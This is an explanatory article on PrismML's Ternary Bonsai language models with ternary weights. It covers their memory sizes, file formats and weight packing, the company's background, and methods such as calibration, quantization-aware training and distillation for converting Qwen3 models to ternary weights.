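# PrismML's Ternary Bonsai: language models with 1.58-bit weights

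## What PrismML released, and the background needed to follow it

Ternary Bonsai is a family of three language models whose weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, take only three values: a positive number, its negative, or zero. PrismML, a company that grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), released the family on 16 April 2026. The models have about 8 billion, 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights, also called parameters, and are named 8B, 4B and 1.7B. All three are compressed versions of models from Qwen3, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This kind of compression lets a model run on a phone or laptop where the original would need a much larger machine.

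In its announcement, PrismML (2026) said the models use roughly a ninth of the memory they would need at 16 bits per weight, the usual release format. The last column of the table shows the 1-bit models that PrismML (2026) launched sixteen days earlier.

| Model | At 16 bits | Ternary Bonsai (April) | 1-bit Bonsai (March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16.4 GB | 1.75 GB | 1.15 GB |
| 4B | 8 GB | 0.86 GB | 0.5 GB |
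| 1.7B | 3.4 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.24 GB |

Anyone can download the models for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. The licence doesn't cover the method that produced them, which remains proprietary. In October PrismML (2026) announced ternary models newer than the April ones, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

### Weights, and where a transformer keeps them

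A language model is a long calculation that takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Weights are the numbers in the calculation that start out random and are adjusted little by little during training until the predictions fit the training text. Almost all of them are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and running a model consists mostly of multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices.

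The Bonsai models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Four parts of a transformer hold almost all of its weights. PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf*, the page that accompanies one of the 8B downloads, lists all four as ternary. The counts below are for that model and follow from the dimensions of Qwen3-8B.

The first part is the embeddings, a table with one row for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. When the model reads a token, it looks up that token's row, a list of 4,096 numbers (a vector), and uses it in place of the token from then on. The table holds about 0.6 billion weights.

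The vectors then pass through 36 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. Three matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. The model compares the token's query with the key of each token up to that point to get a score, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to their scores. A fourth matrix feeds the result back into the token's vector. In "the bank raised its rates", for example, the vector for "rates" can pick up information from "bank" and come to represent interest rates. Attention accounts for about 1.5 billion weights.

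The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288, strengthens some and damps others depending on the input, and shrinks the result back to 4,096. MLP weights make up two thirds of the model's total, about 5.4 billion.

The output head, or LM head, comes after the last layer and turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Like the embeddings, it is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and it adds another 0.6 billion weights.

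Developers who compress models often keep the embeddings and the output head at higher precision, because errors there affect every token the model reads or writes. Apple, for example, compressed its own on-device model to 2 bits per weight but used 4 bits for the embedding layer, according to the newsletter article *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*. PrismML made no such exception and advertises that its models have "no higher-precision escape hatches". The choice matters for a model this small, because at 16 bits the embeddings and the output head of the 8B model would take up about 2.5 GB, more than the announced size of the whole ternary model.

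### Quantization, and why size decides where a model runs

A 16-bit number occupies two bytes and can take 65,536 values. At that precision, a model with 8.19 billion weights takes up 16.38 GB. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits than they had in training. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its 16-bit size.

Ternary weights are close to the limit of how far precision can be reduced. Suppose a group of weights shares the scale 0.05, so that each weight must become -0.05, 0 or 0.05. A weight of 0.047 hardly changes, but 0.08 also becomes 0.05, and 0.012 becomes zero. Each error shifts the layer's output slightly, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Simply rounding a finished model's weights this way would normally produce a model that writes nonsense, so the conversion has to involve more than rounding. The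 "1.58 bits" in PrismML's publicity is the base-2 logarithm of 3, the information in a choice among three values. It excludes the scales, and PrismML uses one 16-bit scale for each group of 128 weights.

Size matters because these models use nearly all their layers' weights for every token they generate. The device has to keep the weights in working memory, since fetching many gigabytes from storage for each token would take seconds. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of working memory, which the model must share with the operating system and other apps. An 8B model at 16 bits therefore doesn't fit, and PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* says it doesn't fit on any iPhone. Larger models exceed the limit even after ordinary compression. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a 27-billion-parameter model at 54 GB in 16-bit form and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version, which is still too large for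 a phone and for most laptops. The model also needs memory for its intermediate results on the text so far (the KV cache), and this grows with the length of the text.

The ninefold reduction somewhat overstates the practical saving, because it is relative to 16-bit weights, which people rarely use when they run an 8B model on their own device. They mostly use a 4-bit version, which takes a little over 4 GB and already fits on some recent phones. Ternary Bonsai 8B is smaller than that version by a factor of about two and a half. This is still a useful saving on a phone, where a 4 GB model leaves little room for anything else.

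### Earlier models with one-bit and ternary weights

Neural networks with two-valued or three-valued weights date from the mid-2010s, when researchers tried them mainly on image recognition. Microsoft researchers brought the idea to large language models in October 2023, when Hongyu Wang and colleagues presented BitNet, a transformer whose attention and MLP weights are either −1 or +1 times a scale. They trained it with rounded weights from the start. The training software kept a precise copy of each weight, ran the model with the rounded version and applied the corrections to the precise copy. The embeddings and the output layer stayed at higher precision.

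In February 2024, Shuming Ma, Wang and colleagues followed with BitNet b1.58, which added zero as a third value. A zero weight lets the model ignore an input, which a weight of −1 or +1 cannot do. From about 3 billion parameters upwards, their ternary models did as well as 16-bit models of the same size that they had trained on the same data. That result made ternary language models look practical, but anyone who wanted one had to pay to train it from scratch. PrismML instead starts from a model that Alibaba had already trained.

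Strictly, a 1-bit weight has two possible values and a ternary weight has three, but writers sometimes call ternary models "1-bit" too. Ma and colleagues used "1-bit LLMs" in the title of a paper about ternary models, and PrismML's April announcement has a download link for "1-bit Ternary Bonsai Models".

The name Bonsai also causes confusion. In 2025 another company, deepgrove, published a ternary language model called Bonsai, with about half a billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch. That model is unrelated to PrismML's, so results for one don't apply to the other.

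### The company

PrismML is based in Pasadena, California, and worked out of public view until 31 March 2026. Its chief executive is Babak Hassibi, a professor at Caltech. PrismML's *About us* lists three other co-founders: Sahin Lale and Omead Pooladzandi, who co-lead research, and Reza Sadri, who is responsible for strategy. Pooladzandi has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he worked on optimization methods for efficient deep learning, according to AI Council's speaker profile, *Omead Pooladzandi*.

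*Apple eyes PrismML’s on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the technology comes from Caltech, which owns the patents and licenses them exclusively to PrismML. Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures back the company, and Google and Caltech have granted it computing time.

Reports agree that PrismML had raised $16.25 million by its launch, but differ slightly on the type of funding. Constantin describes a seed round in March. A Wall Street Journal headline, reposted by the newsletter site Ben's Bites as *PrismML, which says its 1-bit LLM achieves radical compression without sacrificing performance*, refers to "SAFE and seed funding". Under a SAFE, an investor pays now and receives shares at a later round, so some of the money may have come in before March. In July 2026 Hassibi told CNBC that Apple was among the companies evaluating the technology. He called the talks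 very early, and Apple did not comment.

The launch press release quotes praise from several well-known people in computing. Their endorsements may well be sincere, but they are not independent tests of the models, because all of these people have ties to PrismML. Vinod Khosla is an investor, as is Amir Salek, who founded Google's programme for its own AI chips. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is an adviser to PrismML. Bill Jia is a vice president at Google, which supplied computing time.

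### From 1-bit to ternary

PrismML's first release, on 31 March, was 1-bit Bonsai, which came in the same 8B, 4B and 1.7B sizes and under the same Apache 2.0 licence. Every weight in the four main parts was −1 or +1 times a shared scale. PrismML trained the 8B model on Google's v4 TPUs, which are chips built for machine learning. It described the model as 14 times smaller than 16-bit models of its class, eight times faster, and four to five times more energy-efficient.

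PrismML also called these the first "commercially viable" 1-bit language models. The qualification is necessary because BitNet was more than two years old, but it makes the claim hard to check, since viability depends on what a customer wants to do with the model. On the company's own six benchmarks, 1-bit Bonsai 8B averaged 70.5 points, about level with several 16-bit models of similar parameter count, such as Olmo 3 7B at 70.9, but well below Qwen3 8B's 79.3.

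The ternary models give up some of the 1-bit models' memory savings for better answers. PrismML reports an average gain of 5 benchmark points for about 600 MB more memory, with the ternary 8B model scoring 75.5. This closes a little over half of the gap between the 1-bit model and Qwen3 8B. The gain looks worth the extra memory on a phone with several gigabytes free, and the 1-bit version remains useful mainly where memory is very tight.

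The 600 MB is the difference between the announced footprints, 1.75 GB for the ternary model and 1.15 GB for the 1-bit model. The file that PrismML recommends for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on personal computers, is larger, at 2.18 GB, because its format uses two full bits for each ternary weight. A user who switches from the 1-bit model to this file therefore needs about 1 GB more.

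## How a ternary weight is stored, and how large the files are

PrismML announced a size of 1.75 GB for the ternary 8B model, which is what the weights would need in a perfectly efficient file. The files users download are larger because their format uses extra space to make the weights easy to read.

### Where the 1.58 comes from

A run of *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* cases. A ternary weight has three possible values, so one bit is too few, and two bits, which allow four cases, are more than it needs. Storing several weights together in one run wastes less space. Three weights have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations and fit in five bits, or 1.67 bits each. Five weights have 243 combinations and fit in eight bits, or 1.6 bits each. As the runs get longer, the number of bits needed per weight approaches log2(3), which is about 1.585.

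The 1.58-bit figure assumes that −1, 0 and +1 are equally common. If half the weights were zero and the rest were evenly split between −1 and +1, each weight would carry 1.5 bits of information on average. A file could achieve this by using a one-bit code for zero and two-bit codes for the other two values. But a particular weight would be harder to find, because its position would depend on all the values before it. The Bonsai formats give every group of weights the same amount of space, so the share of zeros doesn't affect file size.

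### One scale for every 128 weights

The three values become usable weights through the scale. For a weight *w* in a group with scale *s*,

w = s × t, where t is −1, 0 or +1.

Each group of 128 consecutive weights in a matrix row shares one 16-bit scale, so a row of 4,096 weights has 32 groups. The source for this row-wise grouping is the PyPI page for *ternary_QAT*, an independent tool for further training of Bonsai models. The tool's developer checked its output bit for bit against PrismML's format.

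Suppose that a group has the scale 0.05 and that its first eight values of *t* are

+1, 0, 0, −1, +1, −1, 0, +1.

The weights are then

0.05, 0, 0, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.05.

The next group might have a scale of 0.02, so each of its weights is −0.02, 0 or 0.02. All the non-zero weights in a group therefore have the same magnitude, but that magnitude can vary from group to group.

Each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale, which adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight. The 8B model has about 64 million groups, so its scales take up 128 MB. Adding 0.125 to the 1.585 bits for the ternary value gives 1.71 bits per weight, which PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-mlx-2bit* describes as the theoretical minimum. This matches the announced size of the 8B model, since 8.19 billion weights × 1.71 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.75 GB. The same calculation gives the announced 0.86 GB for the 4B model and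 0.37 GB for the 1.7B model.

Smaller groups would let the scales follow the original weights more closely, but they would take more space. A scale for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight, and one for every 256 adds about 0.06. The group size also has to suit the software. llama.cpp already had two ternary formats, TQ1_0 and TQ2_0, but both use groups of 256. PrismML trained its weights in groups of 128, which don't fit either format, so it shipped its own, as it explains in *Formats & Runtime Support*.

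Other people have converted the 8B model to TQ2_0 anyway. One of them, vinpix, says in *Bonsai-8B-llama.cpp* that the result has the same learned weights. But TQ2_0 stores only one scale per 256 weights, so the weights can be exactly the same only where two neighbouring groups happen to have the same scale.

### The files that users download

PrismML offers the models in two main file formats. GGUF is for llama.cpp and the many programs built on it, and MLX is for Apple's framework of the same name, which runs on Macs, iPhones and iPads. The table compares the announced sizes with the file sizes on PrismML's 8B download pages and its *Ternary-Bonsai-4B-gguf*, *Ternary-Bonsai-4B-mlx-2bit* and *Ternary-Bonsai-1.7B-gguf* pages. The MLX size for the 1.7B model is calculated from its number of weights.

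| Model | At 16 bits | Announced | GGUF file (Q2_0) | MLX file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16.38 GB | 1.75 GB | 2.18 GB | 2.30 GB |
| 4B | 8.04 GB | 0.86 GB | 1.07 GB | 1.13 GB |
| 1.7B | 3.44 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.46 GB | about 0.48 GB |
| Bits per weight | 16 | 1.71 | 2.125 | 2.25 |
| Reduction | – | 9.4 times | 7.5 times | 7.1 times |

PrismML's "roughly 9×" reduction is therefore the ideal figure, while the GGUF file that users download achieves 7.5×. The model's score on intelligence density, PrismML's measure of quality per gigabyte, also depends on which of the two sizes is used.

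Some of PrismML's listings show smaller numbers for the same files because they use gibibytes (GiB), which are 7.4% larger than gigabytes (GB). For example, the 8B file is 2.18 GB, or 2.03 GiB. PrismML's benchmark table mixes up the units for the 4B model, listing its 1,020-mebibyte file as 1.02 GB instead of 1.07 GB.

The GGUF format, Q2_0, stores each weight as a two-bit code *q*. The software recovers the weight as (*q* − 1) × *s*, so codes 0, 1 and 2 mean −*s*, zero and +*s*. Code 3 would mean +2*s*, but ternary models never use it, and PrismML reserves it for future extensions. In the example above, the first four weights have the codes 2, 1, 1 and 0, or 10, 01, 01 and 00 in binary, which together fill one byte. A group of 128 weights takes 32 bytes for the codes and 2 for the scale *s*, a total of 34 bytes, or 2.125 bits per weight.

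This packing is lossless because each ternary value has its own code. PrismML tested this on the 1.7B model by running Wikipedia text through the Q2_0 file and a 16-bit file with the same weights, and the two agreed on the most likely next token every time. Any loss of quality relative to Qwen3 comes from making the weights ternary.

However, converting a ternary model to a general-purpose two-bit format can damage it. llama.cpp's Q2_K has four levels per group, and the standard conversion tool spaces them evenly between the lowest and highest weights. For a ternary group, the levels are −s, −s/3, +s/3 and +s, so none of them is zero. When vinpix converted the 8B model this way, only 33% of the weights kept the right sign, and the model repeated single tokens. vinpix fixed this by choosing the levels by hand so that one was exactly zero, but the file grew to 2.99 GB because Q2_K stores more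 scaling information than a ternary model needs.

The MLX file is slightly larger than the GGUF file for a similar reason. PrismML gives its size as about 2.125 bits per weight, but 2.30 GB for 8.19 billion weights works out at 2.25. The difference is one more 16-bit number per group. This fits MLX's usual format for low-bit weights, which stores an offset as well as a scale for each group. A ternary model doesn't need to store the offset, because it is always −s, but the general format includes it. Using this format meant that the standard version of MLX could run the ternary models from the start, whereas the GGUF files needed PrismML's modified version of llama.cpp.

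llama.cpp later gained its own format called Q2_0, which has one scale for every 64 weights. PrismML's first 27-billion-parameter model, from July 2026, is available in both layouts. According to PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the version with groups of 128 takes 7.17 GB and the version with groups of 64 takes 7.59 GB. The weights are the same in both, and the larger file simply has every scale twice.

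PrismML also publishes the ternary weights in 16-bit form for software that can't read the packed files. This version of the 8B model is as large as Qwen3-8B, and PrismML advises against using it because the savings in memory, time and energy all come from the packed format (*Ternary-Bonsai-8B*). Even if the file is packed, a program that can't calculate directly with the packed weights may expand them to 16 bits after loading, and the model then needs as much memory as the original.

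The label "1.58-bit" thus leaves out both the scales and the unused space in the file. PrismML criticizes other developers for similar labels, pointing out that a widely used "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B averages 2.8 bits per weight, and it presents Bonsai as a model whose bit-width matches its name. Bonsai's file uses 2.125 bits per weight, which is the fair figure to compare with 2.8 and is still lower.

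### Packing five weights into a byte

A tighter format can recover most of the wasted space. Five ternary values have 3^5 = 243 combinations, and a byte has 256 possible values, so five weights fit in one byte where Q2_0 fits four. The llama.cpp contributor compilade used this packing for TQ1_0, one of the program's two older ternary formats. *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58* describes how TQ1_0 stores 256 weights and their scale in 54 bytes, or 1.69 bits per weight. This is less than Bonsai's ideal of 1.71 because TQ1_0 has half as many scales.

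The packing treats the five values as the digits of a number in base 3. The first five values in the example were +1, 0, 0, −1 and +1. Adding 1 to each gives the digits 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2, and the number is

2 × 81 + 1 × 27 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 2 = 200.

Getting the digits back out takes more work than reading two-bit codes. With two-bit codes, the processor only has to pick out the right pair of bits, which is among the fastest things it can do. Base-3 digits would normally require repeated division, which is slow. compilade's format avoids this by storing the number as a fraction of 256 instead of 243. In the example, 200 × 256/243 rounds up to 211. The processor multiplies this by 3 to get 633, which is 2 × 256 + 121. The 2 is the first digit, and the remainder, 121, is the starting point for the next one:

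- 121 × 3 = 363 = **1** × 256 + 107
- 107 × 3 = 321 = **1** × 256 + 65
- 65 × 3 = 195 = **0** × 256 + 195
- 195 × 3 = 585 = **2** × 256 + 73

Each digit then requires one multiplication and no division, but this still takes time. compilade timed the central step, in which the processor multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results, for TQ1_0 and for TQ2_0, which uses two-bit codes. TQ2_0 was twice as fast on an Intel laptop processor, a third faster on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 15% faster on a phone from 2017. These tests measured only the calculation, on ordinary processors. The result can differ when the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights from memory, because a smaller file then helps.

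PrismML adopted tighter packing in September 2026 with Bonsai 2 27B, the successor to its July model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Bonsai 2 27B* that the new format, PTQ1_0, takes 1.75 bits per weight, against 2.13 for PQ2_0, the two-bit alternative. Packing five weights per byte would give the same 1.75 bits, because 128 weights need 26 bytes and the scale brings the total to 28. The language model takes 5.9 GB in PTQ1_0 and 7.2 GB in PQ2_0. An 8B model at 1.75 bits per weight would take 1.79 GB, close to the size PrismML announced in April.

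PTQ1_0 and PQ2_0 hold the same weights, so the choice between them affects only size and speed. PrismML notes in its documentation that PTQ1_0 takes more work to unpack and that PQ2_0 is faster at reading a prompt on all hardware. PTQ1_0 is faster at generating text on Nvidia's Ada generation of graphics chips, where the smaller amount of data saves more time than the extra unpacking adds. PrismML's demo downloads PQ2_0 by default, so many users of Bonsai 2 27B will have the 7.2 GB file rather than the advertised 5.9 GB one.

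Even two-bit codes seem to take some time to unpack. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, compared the PQ2_0 file with a 4-bit version of the original model that was 2.5 times as large. The Bonsai model generated text only 1.84 times as fast, and Bartlett attributes the gap between 1.84 and 2.5 to unpacking. Other work that takes just as long with a smaller file could also explain part of the gap.

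### Embeddings, output head and the parts that stay at higher precision

The sizes above are this small partly because PrismML also made the embeddings and the output head ternary. These two matrices hold 15% of the 8B model's weights and take 0.27 GB at the ideal 1.71 bits. If both were stored at 16 bits, the whole model would need 3.97 GB instead of 1.75 GB, and the ninefold reduction would fall to about fourfold.

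Few developers would leave the embeddings and output head at 16 bits in a model meant for phones, though. A more realistic comparison is with earlier ternary models, for which compilade used about 4.5 bits per weight for the embeddings and 6.6 for the output head. Doing the same here would add about 0.5 GB to the 8B model's Q2_0 file, bringing it to 2.7 GB. Keeping both parts ternary, as PrismML does, therefore makes the file about a fifth smaller. Whether that is worth it depends on how much quality the model loses, and PrismML has not released a version with higher-precision embeddings for a direct comparison.

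vinpix disputes that these parts are ternary at all. The community versions of the 8B model keep both at 4 bits, with the explanation that they are "not ternary in the source". The size of PrismML's own file makes this very unlikely. With 4-bit embeddings and a 4-bit output head, the Q2_0 file would take about 2.5 GB. It takes 2.18 GB, which is what 8.19 billion weights need at 2.125 bits each, with no room for exceptions of that size. The developer of the *ternary_QAT* tool also lists both parts as ternary.

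A few small parts of the model stay at higher precision, mainly the normalization weights. Before each attention and MLP part, a transformer rescales the token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. These weights form short lists rather than large matrices, so compressing them would save almost nothing. The 8B model has 145 such lists, which vinpix's files keep at 32 bits. Based on the model's dimensions, they contain about 308,000 weights, or 0.004% of the total, and take 1.2 MB. PrismML didn't mention them in its April announcement, but for its 27B model from July it acknowledges "a negligible tail of normalization and scale parameters" at higher precision.

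Bonsai 2 27B has more exceptions: 26 million weights, or 0.0976% of the model, according to PyTorchKR's *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a Korean summary of PrismML's white paper. Most of them belong to a type of attention, absent from the April models, that keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with every token. The exceptions add 52 MB, which explains why PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* gives 1.76 bits per weight for the model when the packing takes 1.75. PrismML's documentation describes every weight of the Bonsai 2 language models as ternary, which is slightly inaccurate.

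## How a trained model is converted to ternary weights

PrismML has not published its proprietary method for converting a trained model to ternary weights. On the download page for the 8B model, PrismML names Qwen3-8B as the base, and the file holds ternary weights in Qwen3's layer structure. Other developers have converted the same Qwen3 models with public methods, and their work shows which steps such a conversion needs and how much quality the model usually loses.

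### What PrismML has disclosed

The 8B Ternary Bonsai model has the same 36 layers, kind of attention and vocabulary as Qwen3-8B. PrismML does not mention Qwen in its April press release and describes the models as "built on a novel 1.58-bit weight architecture", but the architecture is not novel in the usual machine-learning sense of how the layers are arranged. For its 27B model from July, PrismML describes the Qwen architecture as "unchanged".

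Ternary weights with a shared scale are not new, since BitNet b1.58 already had them. Besides the ternary embeddings and output head, the procedure that keeps the model working after conversion may be new, but PrismML has not disclosed it.

PrismML has a white paper for each model family, and the *Community & Resources* page of its documentation describes what they cover. The descriptions of the 1-bit 8B and 27B papers mention a "training approach", but the description of the ternary 8B paper mentions only the number format, the group scales and the benchmark results.

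Judging by bopi-bot's summary, *1-bit Bonsai 8B* (2026), even the 1-bit paper seems to give no training details and to credit "mathematically grounded advances" from Caltech.

PrismML has also changed its wording. In March, it referred readers to the white paper for details of its "training". In July, it used almost the same sentence with "compression" instead, and called the methodology "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should work on other model designs too. "Training" and "compression" could describe the same process, because one way to compress a model is to train it further with rounded weights.

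### Rounding, and why it fails

The simplest conversion rounds each weight to the nearest of the three allowed values. For example, if a group has four weights, 0.05, −0.02, 0.11 and −0.09, the scale is the average of their absolute values, 0.0675. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 gives the ternary values 1, 0, 1 and −1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.0675 | Ternary value | Restored, scale 0.0675 | Restored, scale 0.083 |
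|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.0675 | 0.083 |
| −0.02 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.0675 | 0.083 |
| −0.09 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.0675 | −0.083 |

The third weight would round to 2, which a ternary weight can't hold, so the conversion caps it at 1. BitNet uses this rule, with the average absolute value of the weights as the scale.

The scale in the example is too small, because the weight that became zero pulled the average down. With the ternary values *t* fixed, the scale that gives the smallest squared error is

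s = Σ(t × w) / Σ|t|,

which is the average size of the weights that did not become zero. Here it is (0.05 + 0.11 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.083. The total squared error falls from 0.0030 to 0.0023, or by about a quarter, and the file is no larger.

The error also depends on the cutoff below which a weight becomes zero. Rounding places this cutoff at half the scale, which is 0.034 in the example. *TWLA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a higher cutoff, at three quarters of the average absolute value. That would be 0.051 here, so the weight of 0.05 would also become zero, and the error would rise to 0.0031 even with the best scale. For a large group of weights, however, the higher cutoff is usually better, because weights in trained models roughly follow a bell curve, for which the ideal cutoff is close to the one in *TWLA*.

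But no cutoff makes ternary values fit a bell curve well. Most weights lie in a single hump around zero, and many are near a cutoff, far from any of the three values. For weights that exactly follow a bell curve, BitNet's rule leaves a squared error equal to 26% of the sum of the squared weights. Refitting the scale lowers this to 21%, and the best possible cutoff lowers it to 19%. A 4-bit format, with sixteen levels, can reduce the error to about 1%.

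An error of 19% would be serious even in a single matrix. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the noise in the matrix's output is more than 40% as strong as the signal. Qwen3-8B has 252 large matrices, with four for attention and three for the MLP in each layer. As the errors accumulate, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they were trained on.

In *CAT-Q*, a paper on the conversion method of that name, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B to ternary weights using fixed formulas for the scale and cutoff. Its average on five multiple-choice tests fell from 68.3% to 40.2%. Guessing would score about 35%, so the model had lost most of the ability the tests measure.

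### Calibration on sample text

Rounding treats all errors of the same size as equally harmful. In practice, an error matters little if the weight multiplies an input that is nearly always close to zero, and it matters a great deal if the input is large. Calibration takes this into account. The developer runs some sample text through the original model and records the inputs *X* that reach each matrix *W*. The conversion then looks for a ternary matrix Ŵ that makes

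‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared difference between the two matrices' outputs on the sample text. The ternary weights no longer have to be close to the original ones, provided that they produce similar results.

An example with two weights shows why this helps. Suppose the weights are 0.07 and 0.02, the scale is 0.05, and their inputs nearly always have the same value. The output then depends on the sum of the weights, which is 0.09. Plain rounding gives 0.05 and 0, which sum to 0.05. GPTQ, a widely used calibration method from 2022, converts the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error. The first weight becomes 0.05, which is 0.02 too low, so GPTQ adds 0.02 to the second weight, making it 0.04, which rounds to 0.05. The sum is now 0.10, much closer to 0.09, even though the second weight is further from its original value than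 with plain rounding.

Another technique changes the weights before rounding them. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation *R* and its inputs by the reverse rotation leaves the output the same:

Wx = (WR)(Rᵀx).

The rounding error, however, depends on how the rotated weights are distributed. Ternary values with a single scale cannot reproduce the pair 0.10 and 0.05 exactly, but a suitable rotation turns the pair into 0.112 and 0, which they can reproduce with a scale of 0.112. In a real model, one rotation applies to thousands of rows, so the gain is smaller. Zhao and colleagues search for rotations that gather the weights into three clusters instead of one. The disadvantage is that the model may have to rotate the inputs every time it runs.

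Calibration needs little text and, in most methods, only part of the model in memory at a time. In *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted the 8B model on one consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory, too little to hold the original. The card limited them to 64 text samples.

The result depends on the sample text. Malik and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 32% on Wikipedia text and by 39% on general web text. A developer who tests a converted model only on the kind of text used for calibration will underestimate the damage on other text.

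### Training with the rounded weights

Calibration adjusts the model piece by piece. Quantization-aware training, which BitNet uses, runs the model with its ternary weights and adjusts the whole model together, so each layer can be trained to compensate for errors from earlier layers.

Ordinary training can't handle rounding because it relies on the gradient, which measures how much the prediction error would change if a weight changed slightly. A slight change to a weight usually doesn't affect its rounded value. In the four-weight example, −0.02 becomes zero, and so would −0.021 or −0.019. The gradient for that weight is zero, so training would leave it unchanged, even if the model would be much better with −1 in its place. At the cutoff, the ternary value jumps and the gradient does not exist.

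The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. As in BitNet's training, the software applies its corrections to a precise copy of each weight. When it works out a correction, it behaves as if rounding had not happened:

∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ,

where *L* is the prediction error, *w* is the precise copy and ŵ is the rounded weight. In other words, it calculates which way the rounded weight ought to move and moves the precise copy that way.

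Suppose the model in the example would do better if the second weight were more negative. Each training step then moves the precise copy a little, from −0.020 to −0.021, then to −0.022 and so on. The ternary value stays at 0 until the copy passes the cutoff at −0.034, then switches to −1. The precise copy thus adds up changes that are too small to switch the ternary value on their own. After training, the developer discards the precise copies and keeps only the ternary values and the scales.

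The substitute gradient is a crude approximation. It describes the effect of a small change, but a ternary weight can only change in one large jump, which may overshoot. A weight near a cutoff can also switch back and forth. These errors tend to average out over many steps, so training usually succeeds, but the need for so many steps is one reason it takes so much text. Training also needs much more memory than running the model. With the usual training software, the precise copies, gradients and running averages take about 16 bytes per weight, or about 130 GB for an 8B model.

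CAT-Q avoids part of this problem by making the rounding gradual. It replaces the staircase with a smooth curve,

f(w) = [tanh(k(w − Δ)) + tanh(k(w + Δ))] / (2 tanh k),

where Δ is the cutoff and *k* controls how steep the curve is. With the cutoff at 0.5, a weight of 0.6 comes out as 0.59 when *k* is 1, as 0.73 when *k* is 5 and as 0.998 when *k* is 30. A weight of 0.4 goes the other way, from 0.40 to 0.27 to 0.002. The curve has a usable gradient throughout, so the software can adjust the scale and the cutoff while the values slowly separate. Wang and colleagues increase *k* to 30 during the first 80% of the process and use ordinary rounding for the rest. This raised the converted Qwen3-4B's average from 53.2% to 57.1%. When they made the curve extremely steep, with a *k* of 1,000, the average was only 50.8%.

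### Distillation from the original model

Training needs a target. In ordinary training the target is the next token in a text, but someone who converts a finished model also has the original, and the converted model can learn to imitate it. This is distillation. Both models read the same text, and the software adjusts the ternary model (the student) until its probabilities match those of the 16-bit model (the teacher). A common measure of the mismatch is

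Σ p log(p / q),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text alone. Suppose a text reads "she fed the" and continues with "dog". Ordinary training makes "dog" more likely. A teacher might give 40% to "cat", 35% to "dog" and 10% to "baby", so the student also learns that the other two words were reasonable and that "table" was not. For Qwen3, the teacher provides a target probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

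Distillation also helps when the original training data is unavailable. Alibaba has not released the text it used to train Qwen3 or the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. Training the converted model on ordinary web text alone could make it better at predicting web pages but worse at answering questions. With a teacher, the developer can use almost any suitable text, including text generated by the teacher, and still aim to reproduce the original's behaviour. The drawbacks are that the developer has to run both models and that the student will copy the teacher's mistakes.

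More distillation does not guarantee a better result than careful calibration. In the CAT-Q comparison, TernaryLLM-8B, which was distilled on a trillion tokens, averaged 60.0%, slightly below the calibrated Qwen3-8B at 61.8%. However, TernaryLLM-8B is based on an older model than Qwen3, so a better starting model could account for the whole difference.

### What public methods achieve on Qwen3

Among public methods with results on all three Qwen3 sizes, CAT-Q, from Intel Labs China, is the closest to Ternary Bonsai. It produces the same kind of weight, a ternary value times a scale shared by 128 weights. For each group, it learns the scale, a cutoff and a shift that moves the weights before rounding. The shift affects only which ternary value each weight gets, so the finished model doesn't need to store it. CAT-Q matches the output of several neighbouring layers together rather than one matrix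 at a time, so one layer can make up for errors in another.

Wang and colleagues used about a million tokens of web text, in 512 samples of 2,048 tokens each. They compared the results with BitNet models that Microsoft researchers had trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science.

| Qwen3 model | At 16 bits | Ternary, with CAT-Q | BitNet model of similar size |
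|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 71.6% | 61.8% | 57.4% (7B) |
| 4B | 68.3% | 57.1% | 54.2% (3.9B) |
| 1.7B | 61.4% | 51.0% | 48.3% (1.3B) |

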